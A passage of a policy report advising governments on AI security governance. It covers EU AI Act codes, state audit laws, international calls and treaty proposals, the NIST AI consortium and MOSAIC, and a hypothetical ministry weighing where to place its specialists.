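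Purchasing conditions are quicker to introduce. In November 2025 the US Defense Department began phasing cybersecurity certification into its contracts, using NIST's requirements. A contractor that falsely claims to comply risks a fraud lawsuit and triple damages. A small ministry has less leverage over a large AI developer, but several ministries could agree on the same clause and buy together.

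Illinois's SB 315, signed in July 2026, is the first state law to require annual independent audits of large frontier developers, according to the law firm Morrison Foerster's *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI* (2026). The law takes effect at the start of 2027, and the audits begin in 2028. California's SB 53 and New York's RAISE Act instead rely mainly on published safety frameworks and incident reports.

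An audit against a company's own safety framework can show whether the company kept its promises, but a company that promised little will pass easily. A common standard would fix this, and the proposed Standards Authority for Frontier AI would both write one and certify the auditors. A state that accepted both would make audits compulsory but leave their content to the companies being audited. The United States faced a similar problem in accounting. In 2002, after the Enron scandal, Congress moved the job of setting audit standards for listed companies from the accounting profession to a new board under the SEC.

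Liability law can enforce security requirements without inspectors. The EU's revised Product Liability Directive applies to products that reach the market after 9 December 2026, and it counts software, including AI, as a product. If an injured person shows that a product broke a mandatory safety requirement meant to prevent that kind of harm, the court must presume the product was defective unless the maker proves otherwise. Putting a security requirement into law therefore also helps victims in court. The directive covers only claims by individuals, so a bank that lost money because of an insecure model would have to rely on its contract or on national law.

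These tools work better together. A purchasing clause can test whether a standard is workable before lawmakers impose it on everyone, and an audit produces records that a victim's lawyer can later request.

### The AI Act's standards and code of practice

The EU's AI Act combines hard penalties with texts written by others. High-risk systems are covered by JTC 21's harmonised standards, which are late. A voluntary code of practice serves the same purpose for general-purpose models until standards exist.

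Independent experts chaired the drafting of the code, and about a thousand people took part. Model developers also had their own workshops with the chairs. The Commission published the code in July 2025. OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Microsoft signed it, xAI signed only the safety and security chapter, and Meta refused to sign.

Meta must still comply with the Act despite refusing to sign the code, because the Act's duties apply to every developer that puts a general-purpose model on the EU market. The Commission can fine a developer up to 3 per cent of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. Signatories can use the code to show how they comply, but Meta has to persuade the AI Office in some other way.

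The code leaves important choices to the companies. Each signatory sets its own security goal, naming the attackers its defences should withstand. These must include outsiders who do not work for a state and the company's own staff, but the company judges which other attackers to expect. It also defines how much risk it will accept. Some discretion is sensible, because nobody knows the right threshold for a model that does not exist yet. The AI Office then has to judge whether the company chose well, which requires experts as good as the company's.

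In *Regulating AI Agents*, Gardhouse, Oueslati and Kolt (2026) doubt that this arrangement suits AI agents, because industry's part in writing standards, combined with the discretion left to developers, could weaken the limits on what agents do. The Act itself also contains little on deliberate misuse, and most of the detailed requirements on misuse and cyber security are in the code. This is awkward for a security agency, because the subjects it cares about most are covered mainly by a text that companies helped to shape and may decline to sign.

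The paper also argues that the Act largely assumes a system's risks stay fairly stable once it is in use, so authorities can learn most of what they need from a check before release. An agent that plans its own steps and picks up new tools may behave differently a month after release. A binding standard for agents would therefore have to require monitoring during use, which costs both companies and regulators more than a single assessment.

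### A convention, a call and a deadline

Only one international agreement on AI in general is written as a binding treaty open to countries worldwide. The Council of Europe, a human rights organisation of 46 states that is separate from the EU, opened its Framework Convention on Artificial Intelligence for signature in September 2024. The United States, Britain and the EU were among the first to sign. Signatories are not bound to carry out the convention until they ratify it and it enters into force, which requires five ratifications, including at least three by Council of Europe members.

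The convention commits states to protect human rights, democracy and the rule of law when public authorities, or companies acting for them, use AI. For all other companies, a state can either apply the same rules or take "other appropriate measures" of its own choosing. States need not apply the convention to activities that protect national security, and it does not cover national defence. States report their progress to a conference of the parties, which has no power to punish them. The convention could support a law on AI in welfare decisions, for example, but it contains no guidance for developers on how to secure a model.

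France tried a lighter approach with the Élysée's *Paris Call for AI safety and security* (2026), which six countries and ten companies signed on 9 November 2026. The signatories included Canada, OpenAI, Anthropic, Microsoft and Mistral. According to the text, no state, company or international organisation can manage all the risks alone, which helps explain why companies signed alongside governments.

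The signatories of the Paris Call promised shutdown mechanisms, shared alerts about serious incidents and outside testing "where appropriate", but they set no deadlines or common limits on risk. *AI firms sign Macron's Paris Call* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that the French safety group CeSIA thinks the Call lacks enforcement power. The criticism is fair, because a company can decide for itself when testing is appropriate and faces no penalty if it decides wrongly. The two leading AI powers, the United States and China, did not sign, and neither did Google or Meta.

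The Call may still be useful as a draft. Open Magazine's *Macron Sets Out Three AI Safety Priorities* reports that Macron said participants in the Paris talks had backed independent public assessments of advanced models, faster alerts and accountability for developers. Any government could turn the first two into domestic law. Libnanews' *Sécurité internationale de l’IA* (2026) reports that Britain wants to take international AI standards to the G20 in 2027. The G20 includes both the United States and China.

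Two weeks after the Paris Call, on 23 November, UN Secretary-General António Guterres asked countries to develop within a year a global framework for managing AI risks, with independent oversight (Al Jazeera, *UN chief calls for world to agree on AI oversight within a year*, 2026). His appeal sets a deadline, which the Paris Call does not, but a secretary-general cannot oblige states to negotiate. Guterres's term ends on 31 December 2026, so his successor will have to keep pressing states for the framework.

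Tomas Lamanauskas, the deputy head of ITU, a UN agency, said in July that truly binding global frameworks were essentially unachievable in the current political climate, Stokel-Walker reported. That leaves what he called "national frameworks applied globally", along with company policies that reach users wherever they live. Philippe Metzger, the head of IEC, suggested that companies might follow international standards anyway because doing so brings credibility and access to markets, and makes a company easier to finance.

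Lamanauskas's judgement still looks right for the coming year, although he gave it before 22 September, when 21 countries and the EU called for international oversight of frontier AI. Calling for oversight is easier than accepting it, and only six countries signed even the undemanding text in Paris.

### The case for a treaty

Supporters of a treaty argue that national rules leave a gap no country can close alone. *International Agreements on AI Safety* (Scholefield, Martin and Barten, 2025) reviews the proposals and gives three reasons. Harm from AI crosses borders. Checking what developers do will probably require cooperation, because the supply chain for AI chips is global. And states competing without an agreement have a reason to neglect safety, since each fears falling behind. Bank supervisors had the same worry about capital rules. Two of the three writers work for the Existential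 Risk Observatory, a group that focuses on threats to humanity's survival.

One proposed treaty would apply only to developers that use more than a set number of calculations to train a model. These developers would have to undergo audits of their models, information security and management. An international network of AI safety institutes would oversee the audits and could pause a project if the risks were unacceptable.

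Computing power is a practical trigger because only a few companies make the chips and large data centres are hard to hide. It could also provide the sanction that AI standards lack. Member states could refuse chips to a developer that rejected the audits, which would affect the company building the model and not its customers.

The threshold is hard to set. The proposals in the review range from 10²¹ to 10²⁵ calculations, a ten-thousandfold difference, and the EU's AI Act uses the highest figure for its strictest duties. Developers also keep finding ways to train equally capable models with less computing power, so any number would need frequent revision. One proposal has states meet at least once a year to review it, while other researchers suggest a review every couple of months, which would be too frequent for most treaties.

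Audits of the models themselves are another weak point. Britain's AI Security Institute has said that current tests cannot certify a system as safe, and a small change in how testers phrase a question can alter the result. An auditor who ordered a pause on such evidence would face a strong challenge from the developer. Information security is easier to audit because an inspector can check who has access to a model's weights, try to break in and compare the findings with a written standard. A first treaty limited to protecting the most powerful models from theft would therefore be easier to enforce than one that covered every risk. Rival states would also share an interest in keeping such models away from criminals. The treaty would still need the United States and China to take part, since most of the leading developers are based there.

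## Choosing how a government should take part

A treaty on frontier models could take years to negotiate, and a ministry will have to answer invitations from coalitions and committees long before then. It can take part in seven ways, listed here from least to most involved. The staffing figures are rough estimates for work with one body.

| Form | Influence gained | Staff needed | What the public will assume | How to leave |
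|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reading and commenting | Can correct errors, but nobody has to accept the comments | A few days per draft | Very little | Stop commenting |
| Observer | Sees papers early and may speak; no vote | A day a week | The government is keeping watch | Send a letter |
| Formal liaison | Can submit text and comments; no vote | Half a specialist | The two organisations coordinate their work | End the liaison agreement |
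| Technical contributor | Writes text that others approve | One specialist for at least 18 months | The ministry thinks the work is worth doing | Reassign the specialist |
| Board member | Votes on scope and publication | A senior official, with help from lawyers | The government supports the whole programme | Resign the seat |
| Funder | Has a say in priorities, sometimes a board seat | Someone to manage the grant | The government wants the body to succeed | Let the grant lapse |
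| Convenor | Chooses topics, members and what to publish | A permanent team of five or more | The results are government policy | Close the group or give it to a new host |

A greater commitment doesn't always give a government more influence over the text. An engineer who writes the first version of a clause may shape it more than a board member who sees it five days before the vote. TechTarget's *What is the Coalition for Secure AI (CoSAI)?* describes sponsors as a source of both "financial support and guidance", so readers may wrongly assume that a ministry that funds the coalition also directs its work.

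Liaison can achieve a lot when the outside organisation supplies good draft text. The *AI Exchange Charter* describes how the OWASP AI Exchange, a free guide to AI security, contributes to formal standards through liaisons with their working groups. The Exchange says it has shaped ISO/IEC 27090 and the draft security standard for the EU's AI Act. That is its own assessment, but its founder, Rob van der Veer, co-edits the European standard. ISO and IEC generally reserve liaison status for international or regional organisations, so a single ministry would normally have to work through its national standards body.

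### The convenor: NIST's AI consortium

NIST, the US standards agency, has tried the most involved form of participation. In November 2023 it invited organisations to join a consortium that would support the new US AI Safety Institute. More than 600 sent letters of interest in the 75 days allowed, according to NIST's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Institute Consortium (AISIC)*, and by 8 February 2024 the consortium had over 200 members. NIST later put the membership at more than 280.

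Each member signs a cooperative research and development agreement, a contract that US federal laboratories use for joint research with outsiders. Members contribute expertise, data, models or products. According to NIST's *AI Consortium FAQs*, the agreement must name everyone who works on the consortium's business, even informally or briefly. Organisations from other countries may apply, and NIST can offer a different agreement to bodies that cannot legally sign the standard one.

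These agreements let NIST redirect the work when the government changed. Biometric Update reported that in March 2025 NIST sent members a new version that removed "AI safety", "responsible AI" and "AI fairness" from their objectives. On 29 May 2026 NIST renamed the group the NIST AI Consortium and gave it the broader aims of measuring AI, encouraging its adoption and promoting American systems. Existing members did not have to reapply, but they had to sign an amendment accepting the changes.

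NIST expected work to resume in earnest in August 2026, in six task groups:

- One is drafting a proposed standard on how to test AI systems.
- One is building a toolkit for assessing the risks and effects of AI.
- One looks for gaps in the science of AI evaluation.
- One works with IARPA, the US intelligence agencies' research arm, on false output, leaks of sensitive information and attacks on language models.
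- One writes templates for documenting datasets, models and tests.
- One, restarted from the original consortium, compares ways to evaluate chemical and biological risks.

The consortium's aims have since changed again, at least in wording. By 20 October NIST was asking applicants to help build a measurement science for "super intelligence", and it warned that the consortium's activities could change with the government's priorities. An organisation that joined in February 2024 to work on AI safety has seen the consortium's purpose rewritten several times in less than three years.

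Many of the early members are no longer listed. NIST's list of 20 October has 190 entries, including a few duplicates. NIST (2024) named 22 founding members whose names begin with A, and only seven are on the October list. Those missing include Accenture, the Allen Institute for Artificial Intelligence and the technology institute of the AFL-CIO, the American trade union federation. Some may have objected to the new terms, while others may have lost interest or not yet returned the amendment.

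The membership is still broad. It includes OpenAI, Google, the Frontier Model Forum, several banks, dozens of universities and civil society groups such as the World Privacy Forum. CISA, the US cybersecurity agency, is the only federal agency on the list.

### What the consortium has produced

The consortium's known output is modest for its size. Its members first met in person in December 2024, and NIST's *U.S. AI Safety Institute Consortium Holds First Plenary Meeting* lists three main results. Members had produced findings on a template for companies to report voluntarily how they manage the risks of generative AI, identified ways to improve tests of whether a model could help someone make chemical or biological weapons, and assessed the difficulties of preventing deliberate misuse.

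FedScoop's *NIST AI consortium reemerges with new name, scope and call for members* says that NIST has not shared records of the consortium's meetings, goals or accomplishments, so outsiders can't easily tell what it has done. This is slightly overstated, since NIST has given an account of the December meeting, but the list of topics in that account doesn't show who argued for what or which advice NIST rejected. NIST originally promised that the work would be "open and transparent", but it now gives the complete list of activities, with their goals and outcomes, only to members.

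Members can't easily fill the gap. Under the amended agreement, they may publicly describe the consortium only with a paragraph NIST has written, and NIST asks them to submit opinion articles for clearance. NIST has a fair reason to control some of this, because a company could otherwise present its membership as official approval of its products, but a rule against false advertising would be enough to prevent that. The broader rule makes it hard for a university to explain, as a member, why it disagrees with the consortium's new direction.

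A government that convenes its own group can choose the topics and admit critics whom an industry coalition might leave out. But it also takes the blame for secrecy and for every change of direction. A ministry that wants to copy NIST could reduce both problems by publishing the group's minutes and keeping its purpose unchanged for a set period, such as three years.

### Zero drafts

NIST does not issue the consortium's work as a formal standard, because American policy leaves that to private standards bodies. In March 2025 it began a pilot project to give those bodies a better starting point. NIST calls the texts "zero drafts" and develops them in four steps:

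1. It proposes topics and asks which ones matter most and how to define them.
2. It publishes an outline for each topic it selects.
3. It writes a full draft from the comments, then revises it after further rounds.
4. It submits the result to a standards body as a proposal for a new standard.

Anyone can email comments to NIST without joining the consortium. This is much less demanding than joining a national committee, and a small hospital could do it in an afternoon. NIST (2025) accepted marked-up documents, lists of concerns, letters or any other convenient form, and warned that submissions would become public. It also gathers views from the consortium, a working group of federal agencies and listening sessions that other organisations host.

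NIST offered four topics for its zero drafts and picked two. The first draft covers what developers should publish about their models and datasets. The second will give organisations a general framework for testing AI systems, but no specific test methods. This fits the division of labour that Roberts and Ziosi recommend.

The project is meant to save time but has not yet done so. NIST released the first full draft, on documentation, in July 2026, 16 months after it announced the project. According to ANSI's *NIST Seeks Public Comments on Initial “Zero Draft” for AI Documentation* (2026), comments closed on 16 September, and NIST still had to submit a final text to a standards body. If SC 42 had received the final text that day, approved work on it and used its shortest ordinary track, the standard would appear around mid-2028. A thorough draft could shorten the committee's work, but members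 can still reopen any part of it.

The choice of topic matters as much as the procedure. NIST's *The International AI Standards Landscape* (2026) lists terminology, testing methods and security among the subjects that are urgent and ready for standards. Energy use and assessments of compliance need more research first, and explaining how a model reaches its decisions needs much more. A ministry that drafted a standard on that last subject would probably waste its specialists' time.

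NIST can also defend its drafts after it submits them. Its staff already work on many SC 42 projects, including two on red-teaming (testing a system by attacking it), and one staff member edits a standard format for reporting AI incidents. If a country submits a good draft but sends nobody to explain it, the final version may be very different.

### The participant: NIST in MOSAIC

NIST took a much lighter role on 21 April 2026, when it met CoSAI and other publishers of AI security guidance near Washington. The OWASP AI Exchange convened the invitation-only meeting and co-hosted it with the SANS Institute, a security training organisation. The group agreed to start MOSAIC (Multi-Organization Secure AI Coordination). The other founding participants were the Cloud Security Alliance, the Center for Internet Security (CIS), the Berryville Institute of Machine Learning and a second OWASP project,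 on generative AI. People from ITU and the Aspen Institute also attended.

The organisations in MOSAIC wanted to deal with conflicting advice. SANS Institute's *Global AI Security Standard Organizations Gather Under MOSAIC to Reduce Fragmentation* (2026) describes a practitioner who opens ten documents from ten respected bodies and finds ten definitions of "AI risk". The problem is real, but the announcement's figures are about skills, which SANS sells training in. SANS found that 60 per cent of organisations say their teams lack the skills to defend against current threats, and that 27 per cent report breaches linked to such gaps. Neither figure shows how many breaches conflicting guidance caused.

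According to MOSAIC's *Collective coordination on AI security standardization*, the participants remain fully independent and coordinate through GitHub, a website for shared projects. They planned to agree on definitions of basic terms such as safety, security and risk, and to publish a map of who is working on what. MOSAIC's *News & announcements* also mentions alignment with SC 42. OWASP's *MOSAIC* explains that non-members can use the material and join the discussions, so another government could follow the work without signing anything.

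Taking part in MOSAIC probably requires little of NIST, and even a limited result would be useful. Van der Veer (2026), in *MOSAIC is coming to OWASP*, told OWASP's board that the worst case was a map of a few initiatives and a list of issues to settle, and the best case was the organisations achieving "one voice". A ministry should be more cautious about the goal of one voice. Some guides conflict because their authors use words differently, but others conflict because their authors disagree about what works or who should pay for it, and a ministry needs to hear those disagreements.

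MOSAIC also shows how quickly a government's commitment can seem greater than it is. On 7 May van der Veer assured the board that MOSAIC was "not a new identity", only a platform. Eleven days later CIS's *MOSAIC Coalition Launches to Operationalize AI Security Standards and Reduce Industry Fragmentation* (2026) called it a coalition and named NIST as a charter member. The charter was still being written, and MOSAIC's *Roadmap* set 1 August as the date for the final version. Readers of the CIS announcement could reasonably have thought that the US government had endorsed whatever the coalition would publish.

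Hosting also brings an advantage, even on a neutral platform. Van der Veer asked the board to hurry because he didn't want another participant to set up a rival site, and called the moment "OWASP's window of opportunity".

### Terms to settle before joining

A ministry has most bargaining power before its name appears in a press release. It should settle seven terms in writing, and each prevents a particular failure:

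1. Published minutes, with attendance, decisions and objections. Without them, outsiders can't check what the government did there, which is FedScoop's complaint about the NIST consortium. MOSAIC's founders met under the Chatham House rule, which lets people repeat what they heard but not who said it. That suits a first conversation better than a decision.
2. A right to dissent in public. Otherwise readers will take the ministry's silence for agreement. One sentence in the membership agreement is enough: taking part does not imply support for any document, and the ministry may publish its own view.
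3. No exclusive access, in either direction. Members should not see draft rules or tenders before their competitors do, and the ministry should stay free to work with rival groups. This prevents both unfair advantage and dependence on one source.
4. Disclosure of interests, including consultants' clients. Otherwise the ministry may mistake one company's opinion for a consensus.
5. No promise to refrain from regulating. A coalition could otherwise use a voluntary guide to hold off a law, even after the guide had failed.
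6. A route to a formal body. The coalition should say which texts it will submit, where and by when. If it never does, a guide that buyers treat as compulsory may stay under its sponsors' control, and most countries will never get a vote on it.
7. A review date, perhaps after 12 months. On that day membership should end unless a named official renews it. This prevents a ministry from staying on the list for years after its specialist has moved on.

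The second and fifth terms matter most. If a coalition refuses either of them, the ministry should only read and comment. The ministry can be more flexible about the rest. For example, a young group may not yet know which texts will suit ISO, and could agree to decide at the first review.

These terms protect the government's own position, and a ministry may need them even in a well-run coalition. They add to the checks on openness and balance in Circular A-119, which describe how the body treats everyone.

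### An invented example: six specialists and four options

Consider a hypothetical mid-sized state with six AI security specialists and no company that builds frontier models. It can join a coalition like CoSAI as a technical contributor, take an active part in SC 42, send people to ITU, or seek an agreement to test a foreign developer's models, much as CAISI does in the United States.

The ministry scores each option from 1 (poor) to 5 (good). It scores capture risk in reverse, so a high number means low risk.

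| Criterion | Coalition | SC 42 | ITU | Testing agreement |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Access to models and research | 2 | 2 | 1 | 5 |
| Speed | 5 | 2 | 2 | 4 |
| Legitimacy | 2 | 4 | 4 | 2 |
| Low capture risk | 2 | 3 | 3 | 2 |
| Binding force | 1 | 4 | 3 | 1 |

The coalition gets 2 for access because its engineers will talk but won't give access to their laboratories. SC 42 gets 4 for binding force because governments can cite its standards in law, and trade rules encourage them to. The testing agreement gets 2 for capture risk because the ministry would depend on the company it was testing.

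Next, the ministry divides 20 points among the criteria to show how much each one matters. It multiplies each score by its weight and adds the results, so the highest possible total is 100. The table shows four ways to set the weights, listed in the order access, speed, legitimacy, low capture risk and binding force.

| Main aim | Weights | Coalition | SC 42 | ITU | Testing agreement |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
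| Protect the state's own systems | 6, 5, 3, 3, 3 | 52 | 55 | 46 | 65 |
| No preference | 4, 4, 4, 4, 4 | 48 | 60 | 52 | 56 |
| Prepare a law | 2, 2, 5, 4, 7 | 39 | 68 | 59 | 43 |
| Advise hospitals within months | 2, 10, 3, 3, 2 | 68 | 53 | 49 | 64 |

If the ministry mainly wants to protect its own systems, the testing agreement comes first by ten points. But if the ministry moves just two points of weight from access to binding force, SC 42 comes first by 59 to 57. The coalition outscores the testing agreement only when speed has more than three times the weight of access, as it does for the hospital guidance.

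With these scores, ITU can't beat SC 42 under any weights, because it doesn't score higher on any criterion. But if the state's main export markets write ITU Recommendations into their own rules, the ministry might raise ITU's score for binding force from 3 to 5. With the weights for preparing a law, ITU would then beat SC 42 by 73 points to 68.

The developer also has to agree to the tests. If it offers only released models and no unpublished research, the access score might drop from 5 to 3. Under the first set of weights, the testing agreement's total would then fall from 65 to 53, below SC 42's total. The ministry should get the developer's answer before it assigns anyone.

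The ministry can use the totals to rank the options, but not to decide how to divide six people among them. A lone tester would struggle to earn a developer's respect, and a sixth tester would add less than a first committee member. With the first set of weights, the ministry could put three specialists on testing, two on SC 42 and one in the coalition's working groups. Having two people on SC 42 would provide some continuity if one of them left. The ministry could also read ITU's drafts and comment when one affected its work.

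A ministry preparing a law would divide its people differently. It might send three to SC 42 and one to ITU, and keep two at home to write the law and judge whether the standards were good enough to cite. The scoring leaves out this domestic work, but a ministry that sends everyone to committees will have nobody to use what they learn.

### When to leave

Two signs justify leaving at once. One is that the body uses the government's name to oppose a law or sell a product, and won't correct it. The other is that it tries to stop the ministry from disagreeing in public. Other signs call for a letter with a deadline first:

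- The body changes its purpose and asks members to sign before they have discussed it.
- Minutes stop appearing, or leave out the ministry's objections.
- Drafts keep moving costs from suppliers to customers, and nobody gives a reason.
- A text promised to a formal body misses its date twice.
- A developer offers fewer models or less time for testing, but still mentions the government's tests in its publicity.
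- The ministry's specialist has left, and nobody has read a draft for six months.

The ministry may not need to leave altogether. A board member can give up its vote and keep contributing, and a contributor can go back to reading and commenting. Stepping down a level keeps the technical contacts and, if the ministry announces the change, removes most of the apparent endorsement.

If the ministry leaves the coalition, it should publish its reasons and ask the coalition to remove it from the member list. It should also tell hospitals, agencies and other users whether they can still rely on the guidance. Text its engineers wrote will usually stay in the coalition's documents, because contributors generally can't withdraw an open licence, so the announcement should name the last version the ministry supported.
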